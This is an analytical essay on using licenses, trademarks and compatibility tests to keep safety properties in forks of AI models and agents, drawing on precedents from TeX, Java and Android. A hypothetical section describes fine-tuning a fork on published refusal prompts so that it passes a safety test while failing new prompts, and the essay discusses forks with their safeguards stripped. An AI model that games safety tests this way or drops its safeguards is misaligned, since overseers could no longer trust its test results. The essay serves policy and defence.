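Moonshot changed its license for Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026. Willison notes that the new license is no longer called "modified MIT" and goes further than the old one. Its revenue condition covers companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, which broadly means selling access to models that they host. If such a company and its affiliates have more than 20 million dollars in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 or its derivatives. The old threshold was 20 million dollars in a single month, so the new one covers much smaller companies.

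Willison's post does not make clear whether the K3 license also keeps the display rule. Moonshot has since released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, but TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) does not describe the new model's license.

The requirement for a separate agreement may matter more for safety than a display rule, because Moonshot could use the negotiation to insist that a hosting company keep a filter or report abuse. But the rule Willison quotes is about revenue and leaves the content of the agreement to Moonshot. It also doesn't affect individuals who download the weights and run the model themselves.

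### From Clawdbot to OpenClaw

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released an agent program called Clawdbot in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can edit files and run commands. The name was a pun on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Clawdbot was not a fork of Anthropic's software, so Anthropic had no control over the code, but it could object to the name. Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot on January 27, 2026.

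Accounts of how hard Anthropic pushed differ. OpenClaw wrote in its own announcement that Anthropic's legal team "politely asked us to reconsider". Steinberger said in an interview that the company had been "really nice" and had sent someone internal instead of its lawyers, according to Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email*. But The Information wrote of "legal threats", and Steinberger also said that the renaming was not his decision. Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent* notes that in a podcast published three days earlier, he said he had looked for a trademark on the name and found none. Such a search can miss a problem, because a name may infringe a trademark that it only resembles.

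Two days after the first change, Steinberger renamed the program again, to OpenClaw. Anthropic had not asked for this second change. TechCrunch's *OpenClaw’s AI assistants are now building their own social network* reports that he had someone research trademarks first and also asked OpenAI for permission.

Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw*, an analysis by a security company, reports that after the first renaming, cryptocurrency scammers immediately took over the abandoned @clawdbot accounts on X and GitHub. They used them to promote a fake token, $CLAWD, to the project's more than 60,000 followers. According to Briefly's summary, crypto sellers also held the new Moltbot account on X for a short time, until the platform's staff helped Steinberger recover it. Tenable also mentions fake "Clawdbot Agent" extensions for Visual Studio Code that installed malware, including programs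 that gave attackers remote access.

A forced change of name can thus create a safety problem. For a while, many people know the product by a name its developer no longer controls, and anyone who searches for that name may find an impostor. A trademark owner could reduce this risk by letting the developer keep the old accounts for a few months, with a notice pointing to the new ones. The owner would lose little, since people who read the notice would also learn that the two products are unrelated.

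Renaming the agent did not make it safer. Tenable lists flaws that could let attackers run commands on a user's computer, control panels that users had left open to the internet without a password, and a few hundred malicious add-ons in the project's repository. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes how a hacker demonstrated a backdoor while the agent was named Moltbot. The OpenClaw release included 34 security-related code changes, but Anthropic's objection was to the name. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) picked this kind of agent as the software most likely to cause a disaster comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The program had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub by then, so the dispute had hardly held back its popularity.

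### ZeroClaw's rules for forks

ZeroClaw's developers wrote a trademark policy early, in February 2026. ZeroClaw Labs' *ZeroClaw Trademark Policy* (2026) welcomes forks under the project's open-source licenses, MIT and Apache 2.0. A fork must clearly state that it is a fork, link to the official repository, and keep all copyright, license and attribution notices. It may not use "ZeroClaw" as its primary name or imply that it is the official version. Commercial use of the name requires written permission.

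The developers were clearly concerned about impersonation. The policy identifies the only official repository and lists one "unauthorized" fork, openagen/zeroclaw. ZeroClaw's *legal*, the change that added the policy, also added a warning about impersonation to the README, the page that visitors see first. This helps protect people who want the official program, since a fake agent could read their files and messages.

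The policy does not mention sandboxing, permission prompts or any other safety property. A developer could remove every approval prompt from ZeroClaw and still comply by calling the result "FastClaw, a fork of ZeroClaw", linking to the original and keeping the notices. A developer who strengthened the sandbox but published the fork under the name "ZeroClaw" would break the policy. This is sensible for a policy about the origin of software, because the second fork could mislead people about who made it, but it does not help users tell which fork is safer.

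Some of the rules may also be hard to enforce through trademark law alone. If a fork has a new name and never mentions ZeroClaw, it isn't using the trademark, so its maintainer doesn't need permission under the policy. The two licenses still require the maintainer to keep certain notices, but neither requires a link to the official repository. A company may be able to mention ZeroClaw truthfully in a commercial product without written permission, under the nominative use rule from the New Kids on the Block case.

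ZeroClaw could make its name depend on safety, for example by letting a fork call itself "ZeroClaw" only if it keeps the sandbox on by default and asks for approval before running commands. The project would need to define these conditions precisely enough that a maintainer could tell in advance whether a fork qualified. Someone would also have to check each fork, and check it again after updates, to catch lost safeguards and avoid naked licensing. Volunteers could not do much of this checking by reading code, so they would probably need automated tests.

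## Compatibility tests as the price of a name or a license

Since the 1980s, publishers of programming languages and operating systems have used tests to decide which versions may use a name or receive a license, mostly to keep those versions compatible with each other. The publisher writes a specification of what the software must do and a test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether a version does it. If a version passes, its maintainer gets something they want, such as the use of a name, a patent license or access to other software. If a later version fails, the publisher withdraws it. The maintainer can still change anything the tests don't check. Such a scheme could protect a safety property if the specification included it and a test could detect its loss.

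### TeX and Ada

Donald Knuth, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote the typesetting program TeX and published its algorithms. In *A torture test for TEX*, Knuth (1990) proposed that a program be called TeX only if the person who wrote it was happy with how it worked and it produced correct results from the test file TRIP.TEX.

Ordinary use tests too little of a program. Knuth estimated that a typical large application uses at most about half of the instructions in a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. His test files therefore do things no sensible user would, such as setting normally positive values to zero or below, pushing others to their limits and including deliberate errors. He kept adding cases until the test had run more than 99 percent of the program's code at least once. He checked the expected output by hand, which took many hours, and offered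 $327.68 to the first person to find a remaining bug. Another version's output must match his exactly, apart from listed details such as dates and rounding.

The name "TeX" was a trademark of the American Mathematical Society. Knuth also copyrighted the programs and let people copy only correct implementations. The compatibility test has changed over the years, and Clark warns in *Tripping over our own feet* that it "is not a static test". Developers who later extended TeX into e-TeX wrote a second test for the new version. According to *The e-TRIP manual* (1998), e-TeX also had to pass the original test in compatibility mode. A derivative could add features and still show that it had kept the old behavior.

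The US Department of Defense tied a name to a test on a larger scale. It registered the name of its programming language, Ada, as a trademark and had compilers tested against an official suite. The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* gives the results for one compiler in October 1986. Of 2,399 tests, the compiler passed 1,912 and failed none. Another 468 did not apply to it, and the program's managers had withdrawn the remaining 19, presumably because they were faulty.

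The Ada trademark ended in November 1987, and the department then relied on certification, according to a list of common questions reposted in Anderson's *DEC HAS APPLIED FOR "DEC ADA" AS A TRADEMARK IN AUSTRALIA* (1992). In a message quoted in Mathis's *Ada Trademark* (1996), the textbook author Norman Cohen recalled that officials had meant to use the trademark against incompatible dialects but dropped it on advice that it was unenforceable. The department still had influence as a customer because it required its programmers to use Ada. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reports that after this requirement ended in about 1997, officials considered the Ada office less crucial and its funding stopped.

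### What Sun required of Microsoft

Sun Microsystems designed the Java programming language so that people could write a program once and run it on any operating system. This works only if every company's version of Java behaves the same way. Starting in August 1995, Sun licensed its code to companies such as Apple, IBM and Microsoft and required their products to pass its compatibility tests. The test suite grew from about 300 tests in the first version to more than 8,000 in the one released in February 1997, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp.* (1998).

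Microsoft signed its license for Sun's Java in March 1996 and agreed to pay $3.75 million a year. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation* (1999) sets out the main terms. Microsoft could modify Java but could distribute only compatible versions. When Sun released a significant upgrade, Microsoft had six months to deliver a version that passed the new tests, so Sun could raise the standard over time. A separate trademark license let Microsoft put Sun's "Java Compatible" logo on products that had passed.

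In September 1997 Microsoft released its Internet Explorer 4.0 browser and displayed the logo on its website and packaging. Sun ran its tests within a week, and the browser failed. One test compared the standard commands available to Java programmers with Sun's list and produced about 900 errors. The browser also failed all 239 tests for the Java Native Interface (JNI), which connects Java programs to code written for a particular operating system.

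Microsoft seemed to accept the results but argued that its contract allowed the differences. This argument was plausible for many of the errors. Microsoft had left out a single component, which accounted for 792 of them, and the contract allowed this if Microsoft made the component available elsewhere, though Sun said it had not done so properly. A test can show that a fork departs from the specification, but whether the departure is a breach depends on the license. A publisher who uses a safety test would have to make sure that the license prohibits the departures the test detects.

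### The logo and the code

Sun sued Microsoft in October 1997 and won first on the logo. In March 1998 Judge Ronald Whyte issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending, barring Microsoft from using the logo on products that failed the tests. Microsoft did not appeal, and it could keep shipping the same software without the logo.

In November 1998 Whyte went much further, because he found that Microsoft was probably infringing Sun's copyright. Microsoft could no longer distribute operating systems or browsers containing Java unless they supported JNI. It had to turn off its own additions to Java by default in its programming tools, and warn programmers that code using those additions would run only on Microsoft's version. The order restored a missing feature, set a default and required a warning, which is close to what a publisher worried about safety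 would want from a court.

In August 1999, nine months after the order, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It agreed that Microsoft had probably broken the agreement, but Whyte had not decided whether the compatibility terms were conditions that limited the copyright license or covenants, meaning separate promises. The distinction mattered because courts at the time presumed that copyright infringement caused irreparable harm, which made an injunction easier to get. They did not presume this for a broken promise.

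Whyte ruled on that question in January 2000 in *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (2000), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The logo license applied "only to versions" of Microsoft's products that had passed the tests. The clauses that let Microsoft modify and distribute Java did not mention the tests, which were in a different section. The contract also gave Microsoft 30 days to fix a breach before Sun could seek damages, and a year before Sun could end the license over a deliberate breach. Those periods would have been worth little if Sun could have sued for copyright infringement at once. Whyte concluded that Sun had not shown that the compatibility terms limited the license, so it could not get its injunction back on copyright grounds.

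A day earlier, in a separate order also titled *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (2000), Whyte had partly reinstated the injunction under California's unfair competition law. The argument for doing so depended heavily on Microsoft's dominance in operating systems, which created a risk that its incompatible version of Java would become the standard. The publisher of an AI model could hardly make that argument against a hobbyist's fork.

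The order also describes a way around Sun's license. Microsoft had paid two other companies, Tower Technology and Transvirtual Technologies, to build its additions into their own Java products. Tower said its technology contained none of Sun's copyrighted code. If so, Sun's copyright license could not have covered Tower's technology, no matter how Sun worded the compatibility terms.

The companies settled in January 2001, two months before the license was due to expire. Microsoft (2001) announced that it would pay Sun $20 million and could ship its current products containing Java for another seven years. Sun emphasized, as reported in Pinsent Masons' *Sun and Microsoft settle their dispute over Java*, that this permission covered only an outdated version of Java, in products that Microsoft had already changed to comply with the injunctions. Microsoft also accepted a permanent ban on using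 the logo. The analyst report *Java Suit Settled* (Directions on Microsoft, 2001) described the outcome as a vindication of Microsoft's tactics.

Sun therefore firmly controlled the logo from 1998 on, but it never established that failing the tests infringed its copyright. The difference came largely from how the terms were drafted. A publisher who wants a failed test to end the right to copy should say so in the sentence that grants that right.

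### Apache Harmony

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, started Harmony in 2005 to build an open-source version of Java without using Sun's code, but it still needed Sun's tests. The rules of Java's standards process required companies that helped write a specification to license the necessary patents to any version that passed the tests. Apache's *FAQ Open Letter to Sun Microsystems* explains that Apache could release Harmony without passing, but could not then call it compatible with Java, and users would have no assurance that they had the patent rights.

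Sun offered the tests free of charge, but its license limited the "field of use", meaning what people could use the tested software for. Apache gave the example that users would not have been allowed to put an ordinary Dell desktop computer running Harmony in an enclosed cabinet, such as an information kiosk in a shopping mall or an X-ray machine at an airport. Magnusson (2007), in *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, argued that the limits broke the rules of the standards process, protected parts of Sun's commercial Java business, and would prevent Apache from distributing Harmony under any open-source license.

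Neither Sun nor Oracle, which later bought it, gave way. The Apache Software Foundation resigned from Java's executive committee in December 2010, complaining in *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive Committee* that one company could set whatever terms it chose. In 2011, Harmony's managers voted 20 to 2 to close the project (Waters, 2011, *Apache Harmony Project Gets Mothballed*). The test license was probably not the only reason. Sun had by then released its own Java as open source, and IBM and Red Hat supported that version (Webster, 2011, *Apache Harmony is Dead. OpenJDK Wins Open Source Java Battle*).

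Harmony could not get the test on terms it could accept, and the disputed terms had nothing to do with compatibility. The owner of a widely required AI safety test could similarly protect its own business, for example by refusing to test models that compete with its products. An independent body with published terms would be less likely to do this.

Apache's FAQ also states that a passing result would not have carried over to forks. Anyone who modified Harmony and wanted to call their version compatible would have needed their own license and test. This is sensible because a modification can break what the test checked, but under the same rule, the 146 derivative models in the Granite family tree would need 146 tests.

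### Android and Google's apps

Android is the closest precedent for AI safety, because its compatibility rules cover security as well as whether apps run. Google publishes Android's source code, and anyone may fork it. Google's Compatibility Definition Document sets the requirements for compatible devices. These include keeping Android's permission system, under which an app must ask before using the microphone, for example, and a sandbox that stops one app from reading another's private data. An automated test can check much of this, for instance by having one app try to open another's files.

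Google licenses its own apps only for devices that pass its compatibility tests. The published Android code does not include the Play Store, Google's app store, so a phone maker that wants it needs an agreement with Google. Amazon and Alibaba developed their forks, Fire OS and Aliyun OS, outside this system, and the open-source license did not require them to pass Google's tests.

Google made it hard for such forks to find manufacturers. To get the Play Store, a phone maker had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, which barred it from selling devices that ran an incompatible fork, even devices without Google's apps. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) recounts that six of the largest manufacturers refused to make Fire OS devices and told Amazon that making them would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Fire OS may have failed for other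 reasons too, including its lack of the Play Store.

In 2018 the European Commission decided that these agreements abused Google's dominant position. It fined the company about €4.34 billion for this and other conduct, such as requiring phone makers to install Google's search app and browser. In 2022 the EU's General Court rejected the revenue-sharing part of the case and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on July 2, 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026).

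The Commission accepted that Google could require devices carrying its apps to pass compatibility tests. It objected only to the ban on selling other devices with incompatible forks. Google argued that it needed the ban to protect its reputation. The General Court replied that Google had not shown why keeping the names "Google" and "Android" off incompatible devices, which would restrict competition less, would be ineffective.

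A dominant AI company could probably require forks to pass a safety test before they used its name, app store or hosting service, following the part of Google's system that the Commission accepted. It would take a much bigger legal risk if it also forbade its business partners to sell anything built on an untested fork. The company might argue that making a fork change its name protects the company's reputation but not the victims of an unsafe model. That is a better argument than Google's, but the company would still have to prove that the ban was necessary, and the case gives no assurance that a court would agree. Most open-source projects have too little market power for these legal limits to matter, but they also have no equivalent of the Play Store to offer forks that pass a test.

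Phone makers wanted Google's apps badly enough to accept its rules, but someone who publishes a model with its safeguards removed has little to gain from the original publisher's approval. This may be the main obstacle to using a compatibility test for AI. A safety test is more likely to influence companies that sell to cautious customers, or that depend on a cloud provider or app store that requires them to pass.

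### What current AI programs test

Google's approach would work fairly well for the code around a model. A tester could install a fork of a coding agent with its default settings, tell it to delete a file, and check that the file remains until someone approves the deletion. The tester could also open an unfamiliar folder containing a harmless script set to run automatically. This test would detect Cursor's choice to turn off Workspace Trust by default. Checking whether the script ran would be better than checking for a particular warning, because a fork might have replaced the warning with a stronger sandbox.

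The best-known conformance program in this area is for Kubernetes, open-source infrastructure software for running programs across many computers. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project, lets vendors call their products Certified Kubernetes if they pass its tests. In November 2025 the foundation added a program for systems that run AI. Most of its requirements cover functions such as sharing specialized chips between jobs. One is a security requirement that programs have no unauthorized access to a chip another program is using. But a certified system can run a model whose safeguards have been removed as easily as any other model.

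Conformance tests also exist for the protocols that AI agents use to communicate. The Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools, and Agent2Agent connects agents to each other. The Agent2Agent project calls its test suite a Technology Compatibility Kit, the term used for Java's tests. Such tests mainly check whether programs exchange messages correctly, which can include security steps such as logging in. A permission prompt is harder to check. The Model Context Protocol's specification recommends that a person be able to refuse each use of a tool, but a test server can detect only that a request arrived, not whether anyone approved it.

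AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, does test a safety property directly. Its first full version, released in December 2024, graded chat models on their responses to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and weapons. It had 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half kept secret for official grading. Because MLCommons controls the AILuminate name, it can set rules for how developers cite their grades, and those rules can stop a developer from claiming a grade that its model did not receive. But they don't restrict someone who publishes a fork of that model without mentioning AILuminate.

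### When a fork passes a fixed test

Suppose a publisher lets forks use its model's name if they refuse at least 99 percent of 1,000 published harmful prompts. A company fine-tunes the model to answer customers' questions and finds that it now refuses only 600 of the 1,000. The company then trains it on the published prompts until it refuses 995, and the fork passes. An outside researcher writes 1,000 new prompts on the same subjects in different words, and the fork refuses 650 of them.

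| Prompts | Refused | Answered | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 995 | 5 | 0.5% |
| New | 650 | 350 | 35% |

The fork's failure rate on new prompts is 70 times its rate on the published ones, because it learned to refuse the published prompts and little else. This could have happened without any intent to cheat. The company had a list of failures and fixed them, as a programmer would fix a list of bugs.

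A fork can also get a perfect score by refusing every prompt, including a question about which household cleaners are unsafe to mix. The publisher would therefore have to include harmless prompts in the test, and someone would have to judge borderline responses, such as a partial answer with a warning. Sun's tests rarely needed that kind of judgment, because a Java command either matched the specification or didn't.

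Knuth's test was fixed and public too, and it worked well for TeX. A TeX document has one correct result, and Knuth could measure how much of the program his test had run. There is no comparable measure for a language model, which performs much the same calculations for every prompt, so running it on 1,000 prompts doesn't cover its behavior the way running 99 percent of TeX's code covers TeX's behavior. People who want a model's help with a crime may also search for the one strange input that makes it fail, which TeX users don't usually do.

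### Hidden and renewed tests

A publisher can avoid much of this problem by keeping the prompts secret. A fork that fails on 35 percent of new prompts has only about a 1.3 percent chance of refusing ten in a row (0.65^10 ≈ 0.013), so even a test of ten secret prompts would probably have caught the company's fork. The company could still study practice prompts, but it would have to improve the model's refusals in general to be confident of passing.

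Test prompts are easier to keep secret with open-weight models than with hosted ones. A tester can download the weights and run the prompts on its own computers, so the fork's maintainer never sees them. When a company offers a model only as a service, the prompts pass through its servers, and the company could record them and train on them before the next test.

Even a secret test can't rule out rare failures. Suppose a fork refuses all 1,000 prompts in a secret test, chosen at random from the kinds of harmful request that people make. Its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, because a model with that rate would get through 1,000 prompts without a failure about one time in 20:

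0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05

Someone who made 200 attempts against that model would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one harmful answer, if each attempt were independent:

1 − 0.997^200 ≈ 0.45

In practice the attempts would not be independent. A person who reworded one request might fail every time, while a skilled attacker who learned from each refusal might succeed much sooner. The publisher can truthfully say that the fork passed a test on a given date, but not that it is safe against a determined user.

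New methods of getting around refusals also make old tests less useful, so the publisher would need to update the test prompts regularly. Sun's contract with Microsoft shows how a license can allow for such changes. Microsoft argued that it did not have to support JNI, which did not exist when it signed. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Sun had probably kept the right to add it, because the contract referred to Java's programming interface as modified by Sun during the agreement. A license that named only the tests available at signing would not have given Sun that right.

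Frequent changes burden maintainers. In the Java contract, Sun could designate only two significant upgrades a year, and Microsoft had six months to comply with each. A volunteer who maintains a fork of an AI model might need at least as long, as well as help paying for the test. It would be fair to publish the test's categories and some sample prompts, so maintainers know roughly what it covers, and to let them challenge a result they think is wrong.

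The publisher would also have to specify which model had passed. Otherwise, a maintainer could pass the test, fine-tune the model the next day and upload it under the same name. To prevent this, the publisher could record a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and license the name only for files that match. Even a small change to the weights produces a different fingerprint, so anyone could check whether a downloaded copy was the one that passed.

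## Licenses that forbid harmful uses

Many AI publishers set rules for what people may do with a fork instead of using a compatibility test to measure what the fork does. A behavioral-use license lets anyone copy and modify a model but forbids listed uses, such as harassing people or exploiting children. The publisher doesn't have to test anything, and one list can cover the model, its forks and the products that other companies build on them.

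Unlike a safeguard clause, a ban on harmful uses does not require anyone to keep a model's refusals. A developer who removes them may still comply with the license, even if someone else later uses the fork for a forbidden purpose.

This gap matters because models are often trained to refuse many of the same uses that their licenses forbid. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers train their models on human feedback partly to reduce output that would violate their use policies. Meta's report on Llama 2 listed terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice among the risks this training was meant to reduce, and Llama 2's use policy has corresponding items. In effect, every copy that keeps the training applies the policy automatically. Once someone removes the training, the policy works only if people choose to obey it or somebody catches them violating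 it.

A few use policies mention safeguards. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids intentionally removing "safety measures", and Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters in its open-weight Gemma models. Many behavioral-use licenses have no such clauses.

### From "Good, not Evil" to RAIL

Software publishers banned certain uses in their licenses before AI models made such bans common. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, a study of websites that host AI models, Gorwa and Veale (2024) mention licenses meant to prevent military use. They also quote the 2002 license for JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The clause doesn't define evil or name anyone to judge it, so a lawyer asked whether a debt collector could use the software would have had no standard to apply.

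Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, list the uses they forbid. The volunteer initiative behind them began in 2019 and first wrote licenses for source code and finished programs. The initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* sets two requirements for a RAIL. It must restrict certain uses, and it must require anyone who passes the work on or builds on it to keep at least the same restrictions. The prefix "Open" means that the publisher charges nothing and that recipients can set their own terms beyond the required restrictions. A letter at the end shows what the restrictions cover, such as "M" for a model in OpenRAIL-M.

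The first RAIL license for a large language model was for BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience. BigScience then adapted it into OpenRAIL-M, a general license for any model. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 under a further adaptation, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which dropped two of BigScience's restrictions, according to Responsible AI Licenses' *FAQ*. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) forbids defaming and harassing real people but does not explicitly ban impersonating them, an obvious misuse of an image generator.

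### How OpenRAIL-M passes on its restrictions

The CreativeML license grants broad copyright permission to copy, modify and distribute the model, subject to the license's terms. An attachment lists 11 forbidden uses. Some, such as exploiting minors, are usually crimes, but others are legal in many places, including giving medical advice, predicting that a person will commit a crime, and making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights.

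The restrictions also apply to derivatives, which the license defines broadly. A derivative can be a modified copy of the model or a separate model trained on the original's output to perform similarly, a technique called distillation. A distilled model may contain none of the original weights, so it is doubtful that copyright law alone would cover it.

Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative, or offers it as an online service, must include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with recipients and require their users to comply with them. They must also supply a copy of the license and mark the files they changed. Beyond these requirements, they may set their own terms, including commercial ones.

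The maintainer of a safety-stripped fork can do all of this. The license treats fine-tuning as one way of using the model, so fine-tuning is allowed unless its purpose is on the list of prohibited uses. A filter in the accompanying code has even less protection, because the license defines that code as "Complementary Material" and exempts it from the flow-down clause.

The license's requirement that users make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model" might help with forks that miss the original's fixes. But the license does not specify whether a maintainer must rebuild a fork whenever the publisher updates the original, and a maintainer could reasonably argue that the fork is a different model.

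It is also unclear who can enforce the restrictions. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) imagines that a company improves a BigScience model and somebody uses the company's fork to harass a person online. Mitchell could not tell from the license whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company was required to sue. In Mitchell's view, a stronger license would require developers of forks to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and would also let people harmed by misuse enforce the restrictions.

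The CreativeML license has no clause that ends a user's permission after misuse, and it calls the copyright permission "irrevocable". A court might still decide that the permission never covered a forbidden use. The publisher also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no practical way to restrict the use of a file on someone else's computer.

### The Llama and Gemma terms

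Meta and Google wrote their own restrictions. Meta's policy says people must not use Llama 4, "or allow others to use" it, for a list of purposes that is longer and more specific than OpenRAIL-M's and includes military work, operating critical infrastructure, spam and fake reviews. The policy also requires them to tell end users about an AI system's known dangers. Someone who presented a Llama model with its safeguards removed as an ordinary chatbot might break that rule, but a clear warning would probably satisfy it.

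Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* govern Gemma 1 to 3, while Gemma 4 has a separate license. The terms are structured much like OpenRAIL-M, with a similar definition of derivatives and flow-down clause. They apply to Gemma "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", a phrase meant to cover people who downloaded it from someone other than Google. Google can end the agreement over any breach, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives.

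| | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 | Gemma 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the forbidden uses are | In the license | In a separate policy | In a separate policy |
| Whether the publisher can change them later | Not for copies already licensed | Unclear; the policy links to its latest version | Yes |
| What distributors must pass on | The restrictions as an enforceable term, and the license | The license | The restrictions as an enforceable term, and the license |
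| What the publisher can do after misuse | Restrict use "remotely or otherwise" | End the license and require deletion | End the license and require deletion |

If a publisher can change its list of forbidden uses, it can respond to harms it did not foresee. But the maintainer of a fork then has to keep checking the publisher's website, because a use that was allowed at release may be forbidden later.

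Some developers pass the restrictions on. Bode, a fine-tuned version of Llama, has a published *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* that repeats Meta's list of prohibited uses with "Bode" in place of "Llama". It still gives Meta's email address for reporting violations. Bode's users can therefore learn what is forbidden without visiting Meta's site, but following up complaints is left to Meta.

### How common these licenses are

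McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted licenses on Hugging Face in January 2024. Of the 174,163 model repositories with a license, 41,700 (24.0 percent) used a RAIL license. Only the Apache license was more common. In September 2022, RAIL had 209 repositories, about 1 percent of the total. By downloads, RAIL came fourth, behind the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

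RAIL licenses were most common among text-to-image models, which the study attributes to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who publishes a modified version of Stable Diffusion has to keep the restrictions, so one popular model can add thousands of repositories to the count. The figures therefore don't show that 41,700 developers separately decided to restrict use.

In 2025 McDuff and colleagues repeated the count on 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had licenses. RAIL licenses accounted for 12.1 percent and open source licenses for 61.5 percent. These must be shares of the licensed models, since fewer than 40 percent of all the models had any license. That gives roughly:

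650,000 × 0.121 ≈ 79,000 models under RAIL licenses

The number had therefore nearly doubled since January 2024, while the share had halved. The two studies may have grouped licenses slightly differently, but the drop is too large to ignore. The 2025 study describes adoption as increasing, which is true only of the number. It also notes that some publishers had changed course. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, restricted uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license.

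The restrictions also differ from one license to another. For the 2024 study, the researchers collected 77 clauses from seven licenses, including BigScience's OpenRAIL and the licenses for the Llama 2 and Falcon language models. Two of them independently coded the clauses by concept, and the team reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered health care or military uses.

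Licenses word their restrictions differently even when they address the same harm. The 2025 study compares clauses on harassment: BigScience's forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while those for Llama and Gemma cover harassment, abuse and bullying but do not mention disparagement. Using a model to write a scathing restaurant review might break BigScience's rule but not the other two. The 2024 study points out that a developer who combines models under different licenses will probably have to follow the stricter set of restrictions.

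The researchers had hoped to reduce this confusion with an online license generator, which offers 10 mandatory and 15 optional clauses in standard wording. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to create 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests. More than half covered a model and nearly half covered source code. About half of the users customized which clauses to include. The clauses chosen most often concerned deception, breaking the law and malware.

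There was demand for such help. One of four developers interviewed for the 2024 study said licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have. But neither study measured whether people who received the models obeyed the restrictions.

### Hugging Face and the singing Xi Jinping

In August 2023 Hugging Face received a request to take down a model that apparently let users make a synthetic Xi Jinping sing. The uploader had fine-tuned it using an open-source project that converts one singing voice into another. Section 4 of the project's license prohibited illegal, religious and political activities. Hugging Face's staff cited that section and removed the model, as Gorwa and Veale recount.

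It is unclear who wanted the model removed. Hugging Face initially redacted the request, then attributed it to the rightsholder after press coverage. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied pressure. They contrast the case with GitHub's response in 2021, when Chinese authorities asked it to remove similar voice models because they broke Chinese law. GitHub apparently declined to remove them worldwide, and many were still accessible from Europe. A license term gave Hugging Face grounds for removal that did not depend on any country's law.

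The case shows that a use restriction can carry over to a derivative and get it taken down. It also shows that enforcement can do harm, since the model was probably a tool for political satire. Enforcement was unusually easy because the model's name, "XiJinPing Singing", revealed the forbidden use. The host of a general-purpose language model has no such clue about which users are committing fraud.

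Hugging Face accepts licenses of any kind, and its rules let it restrict content that violates "an applicable License", so its staff may have to decide what counts as "political" under one license and "disparaging" under another. Gorwa and Veale argue that when publishers leave enforcement to hosts, licenses become a more expensive and less consistent form of content moderation.

In 2022, a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an extremist message board, to Hugging Face. The company's staff looked for a license or access rule that would restrict the model to research, but could not find one that would work, so they blocked access to the model.

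### Meta and the Chinese military

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese military had used an early version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta responded that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorized and contrary to its use policy. Meta could end the researchers' license but could not make them delete the model.

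A few days later, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta now invites researchers, government agencies and others to apply for permission for uses that the license or policy prohibits. In practice, Meta can therefore treat its ban on military use as a requirement to get its permission first.

The exception is some evidence that the ban had an effect in the United States, because Meta would have had little reason to announce an exception if American defense contractors had been ignoring the policy.

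### Civitai and Stability AI's revised policy

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, tightened its rules in 2025. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), effective July 31, prohibits using its models for sexually explicit content and also covers people who run the weights on their own machines. A new rule can apply to an older release if the model's license incorporates later changes to the policy. The license for Stable Virtual Camera, for example, defines the policy as the version on Stability AI's website, "as may be updated from time to time".

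Civitai, a site for sharing image models, acted before the deadline. Its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability's "Core Models", including Stable Diffusion 3.5, would be removed from the site's image generator. Civitai also withdrew 563 adapters, merges and other derivatives from the generator. It removed sexually explicit images made with any of these models, fewer than 6,000 in total, and gave uploaders seven days to download them.

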